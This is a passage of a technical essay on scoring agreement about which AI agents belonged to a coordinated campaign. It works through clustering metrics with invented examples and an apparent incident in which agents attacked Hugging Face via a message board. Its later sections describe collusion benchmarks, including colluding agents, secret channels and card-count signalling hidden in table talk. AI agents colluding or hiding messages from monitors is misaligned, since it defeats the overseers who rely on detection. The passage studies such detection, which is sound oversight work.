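Suppose A's six agents are the reference. A detector that draws the boundary too wide by adding four agents returns B's campaign, with an ARI of 0.43 and a B-cubed F of 0.82. One that draws it too narrow by leaving out four of the six returns a campaign of two, with an ARI of 0.12 and an F of 0.87. The wide boundary therefore scores better than the narrow one on the ARI but worse on B-cubed.

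The narrow answer keeps only one of A's 15 pairs, so its ARI is very low. B-cubed averages over all 20 agents, and the narrow answer still scores perfectly on the 14 that A left out. The wide answer lowers precision for the six real members and brings it close to zero for the four agents it adds.

Enrique Amigó and co-authors proposed a more systematic test in 2009. They described four pairs of answers in which one seemed clearly better, and required a good measure to give that one a higher score:

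- Homogeneity: splitting a group that mixes two categories into its two pure parts is an improvement.
- Completeness: joining two groups that contain only items from the same category is an improvement.
- Rag bag: adding a stray item to a group that is already a jumble does less harm than adding it to a clean group.
- Size against quantity: separating one item from a large group does less harm than breaking up many small groups.

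In the rag-bag test, suppose agents 1 to 5 are the only real campaign. An answer groups them correctly but also groups agents 6 to 10, which are unrelated to each other. Agent 11, which is also unrelated to the others, must then go in one of the two groups. Either placement adds five wrong pairs, so the ARI is the same. B-cubed gives a higher score when agent 11 joins the group of unrelated agents, because precision there was already poor.

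To illustrate size against quantity, suppose the reference has one campaign of five agents and four campaigns of two. Leaving one agent out of the campaign of five loses four pairs, and so does breaking up all four small campaigns. The ARI is again the same for both answers, but B-cubed scores the second clearly lower. The split-or-join dispute illustrates homogeneity and completeness, with each annotator's version used as the reference in turn.

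| Constraint | ARI, worse and better answer | B-cubed F, worse and better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 0.55, 1.00 | 0.86, 1.00 |
| Completeness | 0.55, 1.00 | 0.86, 1.00 |
| Rag bag | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Size against quantity | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.89, 0.96 |

Amigó and co-authors found the same pattern across the measures they examined. Those that count pairs met only the first two of the four constraints, and B-cubed was the only measure that met all four. They also showed examples to eight people, and more than 90% of the judgements supported each constraint. This is some evidence that the constraints match people's intuitions, though the examples were groups of news headlines built to illustrate the constraints.

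### Are these the right constraints?

Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, accept a stronger version of the first two constraints but reject the other two as general requirements. They call the reasoning behind the rag-bag constraint subjective and say they found no other work that considered it necessary. They argue that the right balance between size and quantity depends on the use. For example, someone browsing photos sorted by person will mostly look at the largest groups and may never notice an error in a small one.

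Both objections apply to campaign labels. Adding one more agent to a group of unexplained agents is reasonable if an investigator will read every log in that group anyway. But if a developer automatically stops every agent in any reported group, the developer will wrongly stop agent 11 whichever group it is in, and the ARI's equal scores are correct. Size against quantity is easier to defend for oversight, because a small campaign can do serious damage.

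Gösgens and colleagues' main objection is that the four constraints don't include a constant baseline, which they think a measure should have. With a constant baseline, random answers get the same average score whatever the sizes of their groups. The ARI has this property, but B-cubed doesn't.

In the invented example, the average B-cubed F against A's labels is 0.68 for a random campaign of ten agents, 0.77 for six, and 0.84 for two. A detector that reports no campaign gets 0.86, while B's labels, which include every agent that A named, get only 0.82. The average ARI is 0 for random campaigns of each size, and the detector that reports nothing also gets 0.

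B-cubed's lack of a constant baseline matters in a boundary dispute because the annotators disagree about the size of the campaign. Gösgens and colleagues agree that a constant baseline is unnecessary when group sizes are known in advance, but they know of no practical application where this is the case. An evaluator can still use B-cubed, but should also report the scores of a random answer and an empty answer. Reporting precision and recall separately also helps, since the empty answer has perfect precision and a recall of 0.75. All of that recall comes from agents that were never in the campaign or from members matched only with themselves.

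*External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) goes further in that direction and treats evaluation as a balance between two competing aims. Its two scores for pairs are based on specificity and sensitivity. With A's labels as the reference, B has a sensitivity of 1, because it joins all 15 of A's pairs, and a specificity of 0.83, because it separates 145 of the 175 pairs that A separates. Both figures are before normalisation.

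### What counts as chance

The ARI's constant baseline depends on how a random answer is defined. In *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, Gates and Ahn (2017) object that the usual model fixes the number and sizes of the groups, although most grouping methods let at least one of these vary. They derive corrections for two other models, one that fixes only the number of groups and one that treats every possible partition as equally likely.

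They also argue that when one partition is a reference, only the other should be random. Their formulas adjust the original Rand index, which is 0.84 in the invented example and gives the familiar 0.43 under the usual model. The alternatives give very different results:

| What the random partitions keep | Expected Rand index | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Number and sizes of groups (the standard ARI) | 0.72 | 0.43 |
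| Number of groups only | 0.91 | −0.67 |
| Only the 20 agents | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| A's labels exactly, with the other partition free | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| B's labels exactly, with the other partition free | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The same labels can therefore show fairly good agreement or much less agreement than expected by chance, depending on the random model used. Gates and Ahn found that the choice of model could also change which partitions looked most alike, and they ask researchers to justify their choice.

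For a dispute about one campaign, the model that fixes only the number of groups is hard to justify. A has 15 groups and B has 11 only because each agent outside the campaign is counted as its own group. Random partitions with that many groups consist mostly of very small groups and almost never include a campaign of ten. Treating every partition as equally likely has a similar problem, because most of the roughly 52 trillion ways to divide 20 agents have several medium-sized groups, and neither annotator would have produced such a partition.

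Fixing one annotator's labels makes sense when those labels are settled, but in a boundary dispute they aren't. The score then changes from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on whose labels the evaluator fixes. The standard ARI at least has the same value whichever annotator is treated as the reference.

Gösgens and colleagues also weaken the objection to fixed sizes by proving that the ARI averages 0 even when the sizes of the random groups vary, provided that every agent is equally likely to end up in a given group. An annotator who picked a random number of agents, then chose that many at random, would still average 0. However, the standard model does take both annotators' sizes as given. It tests whether A's six and B's ten overlap more than a random six and a random ten would, but it does not assess whether six or ten was the more plausible size.

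Sundqvist, Chiquet and Rigaill (2020) raise related objections in *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index*. They say the standard model fixes the group sizes, ignores the randomness of sampling and doesn't suit partitions that depend on each other. Two annotators who read the same logs will usually produce dependent partitions. Their alternative treats the items as a sample from a larger population, so the group sizes can vary. They found that the difference from the ARI could be large with few items but was very small with many. The choice between the two might therefore matter for 20 agents, but probably not for the roughly 1,200 that used the main board in July.

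Gösgens and colleagues would replace the ARI for a different reason. The ARI can rise when the only change is an increase in the number of pairs that one partition joins and the other separates. They prefer the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over pairs with 1 for "together" and 0 for "apart", which has a constant baseline and does not have this fault. It gives 0.53 for the dispute over six members or ten and 0.62 for the dispute over one campaign or two, so it ranks them in the same order as the ARI. In their comparison of eight grouping methods on 16 real data sets, the correlation and the ARI disagreed about which of two methods was better in 8.3% of cases.

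## How uninvolved agents, overlapping campaigns and the unit of counting change the scores

Most of the scores so far assumed a population of twenty and put each agent outside the campaign in a group of its own. Annotators A and B chose neither of these settings. Their disagreement about agents 7 to 10 is the same if the evaluator drops the ten uninvolved agents or adds 980 more, but the scores change a great deal:

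| Agents counted | ARI, singleton | ARI, single-background | B-cubed F, singleton | B-cubed F, single-background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (uninvolved agents dropped) | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The same dispute can score as chance agreement or almost perfect agreement, depending on the row and column. The singleton encoding gives a higher ARI than the other encoding for 20 agents but a lower one for 1,000.

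### Why the ARI approaches two different limits

Under the singleton encoding, extra uninvolved agents add no grouped pairs. Annotator A still groups 15 pairs and annotator B groups 45, with 15 shared. Only the number of shared pairs expected by chance changes, falling from 3.55 with 20 agents to about 0.001 with 1,000. The ARI therefore approaches 0.50, which is the 15 shared pairs divided by the annotators' average of 30 grouped pairs.

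Under the single-background encoding, A groups agent 7 with every uninvolved agent, and B does not. With 1,000 agents, the four disputed agents produce 4 × 990 = 3,960 such disagreements, and only 24 over whether they belong with agents 1 to 6. The ARI equals 1 minus the observed disagreements divided by the disagreements expected by chance. If A had picked six agents at random and B ten, they would rarely have picked the same ones, and they would have disagreed about almost every pairing of one of those 16 agents with a background agent. That gives about 15,628 expected disagreements, so the ARI is 1 − 3,984/15,628, or about 0.75.

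As the population grows, that fraction approaches 4/16 and the ARI approaches the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of agents on both lists divided by the combined length of the lists. Here that is 2 × 6/(6 + 10), or 0.75. In a large population, the ARI therefore measures the overlap of pairs under one encoding and the overlap of agents under the other. The overlap of pairs is lower because A's campaign contains 60% of the agents in B's but only a third of the pairs.

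Dropping the uninvolved agents leaves agents 1 to 10, and B puts them all in one group. B therefore joins every pair that A joins, however A groups the agents, so A's labels match B's no better than random labels would and the ARI is 0.

An evaluator might instead drop every agent outside the reference campaign. With B's labels as the reference, agents 1 to 10 remain and the ARI is again 0. With A's labels, only agents 1 to 6 remain. Both annotators group all six together, so the ARI is 1.

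Researchers who train models to find objects in images often score them this way, using a "foreground" ARI that ignores every pixel marked as background in the reference. *SPOT* (2023) demonstrates the weakness by assigning all the pixels in each image to a single object, which achieved the highest foreground ARI on the Pascal dataset, 49.9 out of 100. The equivalent for agents would be a detector that reports all of them as one campaign. Researchers still publish the measure so that their results can be compared with earlier work. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) does so while warning that the measure can be unreliable.

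### How easy cases fill up B-cubed

Under the singleton encoding, every uninvolved agent has perfect precision and recall. The dispute between A and B lowers the sum of the agents' precision scores by 6 however many agents there are, so average precision is 4/10 with ten agents, 14/20 with twenty and 994/1,000 with a thousand.

This also happens in coreference resolution, the task of finding words and phrases that refer to the same thing. In *A Rule Based Solution to Co-reference Resolution in Clinical Text* (2025), 30% to 60% of the mentions were singletons, meaning that no other mention in the text referred to the same thing. A system that linked nothing would still get credit for all of them.

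*Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution* (Cattan, Eirew and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on news articles. A baseline that linked nothing had a B-cubed F of 62.3 out of 100 with singletons included and 0 without them. Leaving out singletons also lowered the scores of three real systems by 12 to 14 points, though their ranking stayed the same when they all received the correct mentions.

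As a remedy, Cattan and colleagues recommend removing groups of one from both the reference and the answer. A system still loses points for putting an agent that belongs alone into a larger group. With A's labels as the reference, six of B's ten agents then have a precision of 0.6 and the other four have 0, for an average of 0.36. Recall is 1, so F is 0.53. F stays at 0.53 however many uninvolved agents there are, and a detector that reports nothing gets 0.

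### Attackers or board users

Real populations of agents can contain far more easy cases than these articles did. Suppose one annotator labels the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and another labels all roughly 1,200 that used the main message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so assume a population of 20,000. Neither annotator labels the other 18,800, which are 94% of the total.

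| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| ARI, singleton encoding | 0.51 |
| ARI, single-background encoding | 0.70 |
| B-cubed F, singleton encoding | 0.98 |
| Dice overlap of the two lists | 0.74 |

The B-cubed score is close to perfect even though the annotators disagree about 500 agents. A detector that reported no campaign would score 0.982 against the 700 attackers, slightly more than the 0.980 for a detector that reported all 1,200 board users, including every attacker.

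The assumed population matters less for the ARI. With 50,000 agents, the ARI would stay at 0.51 under the singleton encoding and rise to 0.72 under the single-background encoding, while B-cubed would reach 0.99. Restricting the population to the 1,200 board users would lower the ARI to 0 and B-cubed to 0.51. Someone who had only the logs OpenAI retrieved by searching for use of the board would be in nearly the same situation, because the search removed nearly all the easy cases.

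### Arguments for and against each encoding

The singleton encoding is more believable for uninvolved agents, because two agents that never reached the board had no more to do with each other than with the attackers. It also keeps the score sensitive to the number of campaigns. In the dispute over whether ten agents formed one campaign or two campaigns of five, a population of 1,000 gives an ARI of 0.62 under the singleton encoding and 0.999 under the single-background encoding. The dispute barely lowers the second score because the annotators agree about the background, and pairs of background agents vastly outnumber all other pairs.

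One argument for the single-background encoding is that a detector's job includes correctly leaving agents out. *The Background Also Matters* (2023) makes a similar argument about images and proposes an "all-ARI" that includes the background as a group. For a single campaign in a large population, the encoding also makes the ARI close to the Dice overlap, which is easy to explain to someone who wants to know how closely two lists match.

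But the ARI compares how agents are grouped, regardless of which group is the background. If A's labels are the reference, a detector that reports agents 7 to 20 as the campaign has picked exactly the wrong agents, yet its ARI is 1 because it divides the population into the same two groups as A. The same problem affects the original dispute. A puts agents 7 to 10 in the background and B puts them in the campaign, but both keep them together, so the ARI counts the six pairs among them as agreement. In the comparison between the attackers and the board users, it counts 124,750 such pairs.

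Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, identifies a flaw in the measures for comparing groupings that contain outliers, which are items that fit no group. These measures require the evaluator to either ignore the outliers or treat them as an ordinary group. Hennig would count two outliers as a matching pair only if the other grouping also treats both as outliers.

DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge (2026), in *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers*, propose a score that avoids both encodings. It has two parts:

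1. Match each campaign with the most similar campaign on the other side by intersection over union, which is 0.60 for A and B.
2. Compare the two sets of outliers in the same way. A leaves out fourteen agents and B leaves out ten of the same ones, which gives 10/14, or 0.71.

The evaluator weights each part by the share of agents it covers, first using A's labels and then B's, and averages the two results. A and B score 0.67. This score also distinguishes an outlier from a campaign of one, so an annotator can record a lone attacker without treating it like an agent that did nothing wrong. However, outliers inflate the score much as singletons inflate B-cubed. With 1,000 agents it rises to 0.99, while the campaign part alone stays at 0.60.

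Reporting the two parts separately would solve that problem. *Iterative Subsampling in Solution Path Clustering of Noisy Big Data* (2014) does something similar, calculating one ARI for the items a method has grouped and another for how well it identifies noise. But its score for grouped items would not help here, because with B's single campaign as the answer, that score covers only agents 1 to 10 and falls to 0, as it does when the evaluator drops the uninvolved agents.

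For a dispute about one campaign, the evaluator should probably avoid both encodings and report the Dice overlap, along with the number of agents that only one annotator included. With several campaigns, the evaluator needs a measure of grouping, and the singleton encoding is the better default because it can show that one annotator split a group of agents that another treated as a single campaign. In both cases, a score means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of uninvolved agents.

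### Agents, messages or actions

The evaluator must also choose what to count as one item. If each agent is an item, an agent that posted a thousand messages has the same weight as one that posted a single message, but if each message is an item, it has a thousand times the weight.

Agents on the main board shared files by splitting them into fragments and posting each fragment as a separate entry. In METR's full copy of the board, 1,048,169 of the 1,200,597 entries are fragments of 5,855 files, or about 179 per file. Any score calculated over entries would therefore mostly measure whether annotators agreed about file sharing.

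Suppose two annotators agree that 100 messages belong to a campaign and disagree only about whether a file of 179 fragments does too. If the file counts as one item, their lists have 100 and 101 items and a Dice overlap of 0.995. Counting each fragment separately makes the lists 100 and 279 items long and lowers the overlap to 0.53. The ARI falls further, from 0.99 to 0.23 in a large population under the singleton encoding, because it counts pairs of items.

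This counts one disagreement as 179. The fragments are also poor evidence of separate decisions, because many agents used scripts to send them. METR labelled each fragment with the number of fragments in its file, so that an analyst could count each file once by weighting each fragment by one divided by that number. With this weighting, files would be about 8% of the files and messages that METR could identify, compared with 87% of the raw entries.

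A "message" can mean any attempted post or only one that reached the board. METR built a dataset of about 110,000 messages from the agents' transcripts, well above the number of messages and files it had identified on the board. It suspects that much of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. An annotator might want to keep these failed attempts when studying the agents' intentions, but should remove them when measuring what other agents could read.

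Weighting messages by importance also changes the scores. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack on Hugging Face. Among those that a model had rated as highly important, the share was about 90%. For some charts, METR weighted each message by the square of a 1-to-5 rating of how much it changed what its reader did, so a message rated 5 counted 25 times as much as one rated 1. Weighting may be closer to what an investigator cares about than a raw count, but it makes the score depend on another model's judgement.

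In image research, counting objects instead of pixels can change which system scores higher. *xMOD* (2025) notes that ARI scores over pixels favour systems that get large objects right, so it also reports a score that counts objects. On the TRI-PD dataset, the earlier system DIOD scores higher than the two-dimensional version of xMOD on all-ARI (66.1 against 64.7), but lower on the object-based score (30.6 against 35.5).

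Agents are the natural unit to count when an overseer has to decide which ones to stop, because the overseer stops whole agents rather than individual messages. Actions are a suitable unit for an investigator who wants to know how much of the damage a label covers. Log entries are the easiest to count but are rarely the right unit for either purpose.

### When an agent belongs to two campaigns

The standard ARI requires each agent to belong to exactly one group, so it cannot handle the July agents that worked in a task team while taking part in the attack. If an agent belongs to two campaigns, it appears in two rows of the contingency table. The row totals then add up to more than the number of agents, and the correction for chance no longer works.

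Suppose that among the twenty agents, Annotator C records two campaigns, agents 1 to 6 and agents 6 to 10, with agent 6 in both. Annotator D records agents 1 to 6 and agents 7 to 10. They disagree only about whether agent 6 also belongs to the second campaign. An evaluator could force C's labels into a partition in several ways, or use a measure that allows overlap:

| Treatment of C's labels | Measure | Score |
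|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 only in the first campaign | ARI | 1.00 |
| Agent 6 only in the second campaign | ARI | 0.75 |
| Both campaigns merged into one | ARI | 0.57 |
| Agent 6 in both | Omega index | 0.90 |
| Agent 6 in both | Extended B-cubed F | 0.97 |

Keeping agent 6 only in the first campaign hides the annotators' dispute completely, and merging the campaigns makes it look much larger than it was.

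Linda Collins and Clyde Dent introduced the omega index in 1988 as a version of the ARI for overlapping groups, and it equals the ARI when no groups overlap. *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) gives the calculation. Two annotators agree about a pair of agents if they put the pair together in exactly the same number of groups, including none. Of the 190 pairs, C puts 25 together once and never puts the other 165 together, while D puts 21 together once and never puts the other 169 together. They agree on 21 pairs that are together and 165 that are apart, so their observed agreement is 186/190 = 0.979. The agreement expected by chance is (25 × 21 + 165 × 169)/190², or 0.787. The omega index is therefore (0.979 − 0.787)/(1 − 0.787), or 0.90.

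Amigó and co-authors extended B-cubed in a similar way, with a formula that *On the evaluation potential of quality functions in community detection* (2015) restates. For each agent, the evaluator looks at every agent that shares a group with it, itself included, and checks how many of those shared groups the other annotator also recorded. With C's labels as the reference and D's as the answer, precision is 1. Recall works out as follows:

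| Agents | Recall for each | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 | D keeps all their shared groups |
| 6 | 0.55 | D keeps its links to agents 1–5 and half of its link to itself, out of ten |
| 7–10 | 0.80 | D loses the link to agent 6, one of five |
| 11–20 | 1 | Each is in a group of one |

Average recall is 18.75/20, or 0.94, so F is 0.97. Agent 6's low recall shows where the dispute is. As *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes, extended B-cubed gives the same result as ordinary B-cubed when no groups overlap, so it also has the problem with easy cases.

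The omega index is strict about pairs that share several groups. If one annotator puts two agents in both a task team and the attack, and another puts them only in the attack, the index gives no credit for their agreement on the attack. DeWolfe and colleagues call the index "quite harsh" for this reason. Extended B-cubed would give half credit.

The omega index can also be too lenient, because it does not measure whether different pairs belong to the same group. Suppose one annotator records a campaign of agents 1, 2 and 3, and another records three separate partnerships: 1 with 2, 1 with 3, and 2 with 3. Each pair shares exactly one group in both accounts, so the index is 1. Yet an investigator would look for different evidence of a three-agent campaign than of three separate partnerships. DeWolfe and colleagues' score is 1 only if the two sets of groups are identical.

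### When membership is partial

A label can also put an agent partly in a campaign, for example with a membership of 0.5. To use the ordinary ARI, the evaluator would have to round this to 0 or 1, which loses the information the annotator meant to record. Amodio and colleagues point out that several earlier versions of the Rand index for partial membership could give even two identical labellings a score below 1.

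Their own measure, the adjusted concordance index, avoids this. For each annotator, it calculates how similar each pair of agents' memberships are, then it averages the differences between the annotators over all pairs. It estimates chance agreement by shuffling the pair similarities. When every membership is 0 or 1, the result is practically the same as the ARI.

Suppose a fifth annotator gives agents 1 to 6 full membership, agents 7 to 10 a membership of 0.5, and the rest none. If non-membership is treated as a second group, as in the single-background encoding, this annotator scores 0.66 against both A and B, who score only 0.33 against each other. However, the index would be the same whether 0.5 meant that the agents were half involved or that the annotator was evenly unsure whether they were involved. Annotators should record which of the two they mean, because more logs might settle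 the uncertainty but would not change an agent's half-involvement.

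## How the choice of reference labels changes a detector's score

An evaluator who has settled on a measure, an encoding and a population must still choose the reference labels. Suppose that in the invented example a narrow detector reports Annotator A's campaign (agents 1 to 6), a wide detector reports Annotator B's (agents 1 to 10), and a middle detector reports agents 1 to 8. Under the singleton encoding, the scores are:

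| Detector | ARI against A | ARI against B | Mean ARI | B-cubed F against A | B-cubed F against B | Mean F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (1–6) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.912 |
| Middle (1–8) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.909 |
| Wide (1–10) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.912 |

### Mean or worst case

An evaluator with both sets of labels could average each detector's scores. The narrow and wide detectors have a higher mean ARI (0.72) than the middle one (0.69). An evaluator who compares the detectors' lowest scores would instead choose the middle detector, whose lowest ARI is 0.66, against 0.43 for the other two. The middle detector also has the better lowest B-cubed score (0.91 against 0.82), but the mean B-cubed scores are almost equal.

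The result would also hold if the middle detector reported agents 1 to 7 or 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 8. It would still have a lower mean ARI (0.69 or 0.70) and a better worst case (0.57 or 0.54) than the narrow and wide detectors.

The pattern also holds when one annotator labels the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and the other labels all 1,200 board users, again in an assumed population of 20,000. A detector that reported the attackers and half of the other board users would have a mean ARI of 0.74 and a worst case of 0.70, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for a detector that copied either annotator.

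The reason the annotators disagree determines whether the middle detector's good worst-case score reflects sensible labelling. Suppose agents 7 to 10 all did the same thing, such as reading a shared plan without acting on it. No consistent rule would include agents 7 and 8 but leave out agents 9 and 10, so the middle detector makes two errors whichever rule is right. Its worst case is better only because the narrow and wide detectors each make four errors under the rule they don't follow. But if the evidence about each agent was thin, and agents 7 and 8 were the likelier members, it would be sensible to include only those two. An evaluator can tell which case applies by reading the four agents' logs, but not by comparing scores.

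The mean score estimates how well a detector would serve an overseer whose definition of a campaign is equally likely to match A's or B's. The worst-case score suits an overseer who must choose a detector before knowing which definition will matter. An overseer who already has a specific purpose needs neither score and should test the detectors against labels made for that purpose.

The mean also depends on who labels the agents. If a third annotator puts agents 1 to 8 in the campaign, the mean ARI becomes 0.70 for the narrow detector, 0.79 for the middle one and 0.72 for the wide one. The middle detector moves from last to first, although A's and B's labels and the detectors' outputs have not changed.

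### Merging several annotators into one reference

Instead of averaging scores, an evaluator can merge the annotators' lists and score each detector once. The intersection keeps the agents that every annotator included, the union keeps those that any annotator included, and a majority vote keeps those that more than half included. With the same three annotators, each detector is perfect under one of these rules:

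| Reference | Agents in the campaign | ARI, narrow | ARI, middle | ARI, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1–6 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Majority | 1–8 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Union | 1–10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Someone who already knew what the detectors had reported could make any of them win by choosing the rule.

As more people label, the intersection also shrinks and the union grows. Suppose five annotators each miss 10% of the real members and wrongly include 2% of the outsiders, and their errors are independent. The intersection would keep only 59% of the real members (0.9⁵), while the union would include nearly 10% of the outsiders (1 − 0.98⁵). In a population with thousands of outsiders, most of the union could be mistakes. A majority vote would miss fewer than 1% of the real members and include almost no outsiders.

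A majority vote is therefore the best of the three at removing slips, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement about the rule. If three of the five annotators count silent readers as members and two don't, the result follows the majority's definition. A majority vote can also produce a list that no annotator gave. For example, if the third annotator had named agents 1 to 4, 7 and 8, a majority would still have put agents 1 to 8 in the campaign.

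With several campaigns, voting on pairs of agents can even produce a contradiction. Suppose one annotator groups agents 1 and 2, another groups agents 2 and 3, and a third groups all three. The majority then puts agent 1 with agent 2 and agent 2 with agent 3, but not agent 1 with agent 3. An evaluator who merged all the linked agents into one group would get the third annotator's answer, which neither of the other two chose.

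Researchers met this problem when separating conversations mixed together in online chat channels. In *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*, Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to link each message to the message or messages it answered, and treated every chain of linked messages as one conversation. On the test messages from a technical support channel, the annotators agreed well about links (kappa of 0.74) but much less about whole conversations (F1 of 0.495 for exact matches), because a single link can merge two conversations. One disputed link between two ten-message conversations changes whether 100 pairs of messages are grouped together.

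Kummerfeld and colleagues also merged the output of ten copies of their model, each trained from a different random starting point. These outputs were the model's answers rather than reference labels, but merging works the same way for both.

| What the merged answer keeps | Overlap with the reference conversations | Reported conversations that were exactly right | Reference conversations recovered exactly |
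|---|---|---|---|
| Every link that any copy predicted | 62.5% | 40.4% | 28.5% |
| Only links that all ten predicted | 76.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Only whole conversations that all ten produced | 26.6% | 67.0% | 21.1% |

Requiring all ten copies to agree gave the best overlap when applied to links but the worst when applied to whole conversations. The overlap for whole conversations was 26.6%, slightly below the 27.6% for a baseline that put every message in one conversation. An evaluator who keeps only the campaigns whose boundaries all annotators drew identically would likewise probably lose most of the disputed ones.

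### What NARCBench tests

A score that measures only whether a detector reports a campaign when one is present would not show any of these differences. The example contains a campaign and all three detectors report one, so all three get full marks. A detector that reported only agents 11 and 12 would also get full marks, even though its ARI against either annotator is −0.01.

NARCBench, the benchmark that Rose and colleagues built, scores presence. Each run has four language-model agents. In a collusion run, two of them receive secret instructions and a private channel, while in a control run all four are honest. The benchmark has three parts:

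- Core has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields, such as which of two patients should receive a liver.
- Transfer has six other kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing.
- Stego is a blackjack game in which one colluder tells the other about the card count through ordinary table talk.

The detectors read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Rose and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Core to tell colluders from honest agents. The classifier gives each agent a "deception score". They tried five ways of combining the agents' scores or activations into one number for each run. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run gets a higher number than a randomly chosen control run. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

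On Core, the best methods scored 1.00 with all four models tested. On Stego, the best method for each model scored at least 0.99. Scores were lower on Transfer, where the best method ranged from 0.72 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 70B. Even with Llama, the best method caught 38% of the Transfer collusion runs when the threshold allowed only 1% of control runs to raise a false alarm.

The benchmark does not score whether a detector picks out the right agents, and one of the five methods, Deception Split, can detect collusion without doing so. It subtracts the average of the two lowest deception scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, whichever agents have the high scores. A classifier that gave both honest agents high scores and both colluders low ones would detect the collusion just as well.

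The benchmark could test membership with little extra work, since the researchers know which two agents had the secret instructions. Under the statistical assumptions behind Deception Split, the two highest-scoring agents are also the best guess at the colluding pair. But that guess depends on knowing there are exactly two colluders, and in a boundary dispute, annotators usually disagree about the size of the group.

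Even the presence of collusion is harder to detect in a larger group of agents. With four Qwen3-32B agents, two of them colluding, the best AUROC on Transfer was 0.88. With eight agents, it was 0.64 with two colluders, 0.71 with three and 0.74 with four.

### What Colosseum tests

*Colosseum* tests whether a subset of agents pursued a hidden aim at the expense of the task they shared. Nakamura and colleagues have agents divide up work, such as software tickets or hospital transfers, in an environment that assigns a reward to every combination of choices. Two agents get a secret channel, usually without any instruction to collude. The researchers measure regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have had by choosing differently. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the pair. A language model also rates the messages for signs of collusion.

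Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models and found that most showed some tendency to collude once they had the secret channel. However, the models that showed signs of collusion in their messages were often not the ones that showed them in their actions. In an earlier version of the study with six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini showed signs in both, two Kimi K2 models only in their messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini only in their actions. A reference based only on messages would label four models as collusive, as would one based only on actions, but they would share just two models. A reference that required both signs would label those two, and one that accepted either would label all six. The choice of reference can therefore matter even when a detector only has to decide whether collusion is present.

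The coalition advantage depends on which agents count as members, and the researchers decide in advance which two form the coalition. Suppose a group has six agents. The two with the secret channel each have a regret of 0.1, a third agent that went along with their plan also has 0.1, and the other three have 0.5. If the coalition is the original pair, the others average 0.4 and the advantage is 0.3. If the third agent counts as a member, the others average 0.5 and the advantage rises to 0.4. Someone auditing a real system would have to decide whether that agent is a member before calculating the score.

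Nakamura and colleagues recognise that the boundary between cooperative and collusive agents is "rarely so clean", and their theory lets each agent give a different weight to the hidden aim. But their main measurements start from a fixed coalition. Good scores on both *Colosseum* and NARCBench therefore would not show that a detector handles agents 7 to 10 correctly.

### Leaving out the unclear cases

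A benchmark's labels also depend on which cases its makers exclude. In Core, the agents with secret instructions didn't always collude. Rose and colleagues kept a collusion run only if both of those agents voted for their assigned option and their messages showed signs of coordination, which left 36 of the 50 runs. They acknowledge that some excluded runs could count as collusion under a looser criterion. An earlier version of the paper excluded only four scenarios, though the runs may have changed between versions.

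The rule was looser in Stego. In 9 of the 20 blackjack games, the correlation between the colluder's bets and the card count was below 0.5, so the scheme was working poorly or not at all. Rose and colleagues kept these games because the agents were still attempting the scheme. This was reasonable, but if they had required effective collusion, as they did in Core, they might have dropped almost half the games.

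Strict filtering makes sense for training, since a classifier learns little from a colluder that ignored its instructions. But in an evaluation, it can remove the cases on which detectors differ. Suppose an evaluator drops agents 7 to 10 from the invented example because the annotators disagree about them. Among the sixteen agents that remain, the narrow, middle and wide detectors all report exactly agents 1 to 6, so each gets an ARI and a B-cubed F of 1.

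Security researchers raised a similar concern about malware. Several methods for automatically sorting malicious programs into families had achieved high accuracy in published tests, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *On challenges in evaluating malware clustering*, suspected that the way earlier researchers had chosen their reference data made the task too easy. To test this, they tried plagiarism-detection algorithms, which were not designed to handle the ways malware disguises itself. Some results supported their suspicion and others did not. They still warned that high accuracy may mean little if the test data has an unrepresentative mix of large and small families.

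Family sizes affect a method's score. Suppose 90 of 100 programs belong to one family and the other ten are unrelated. A method that puts all 100 in one group distinguishes nothing, yet it has a B-cubed F of 0.90. If the programs instead belong to ten families of ten, the same grouping scores 0.18.

Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues explain in *AVCLASS* that malware analysts often took reference labels from antivirus engines, which were well known to be inconsistent, because they often had nothing else to go on. Overseers of AI agents have an advantage because a developer can usually read its own agents' logs, but the logs do not settle which agents belong to a campaign.

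### Is human agreement a ceiling?

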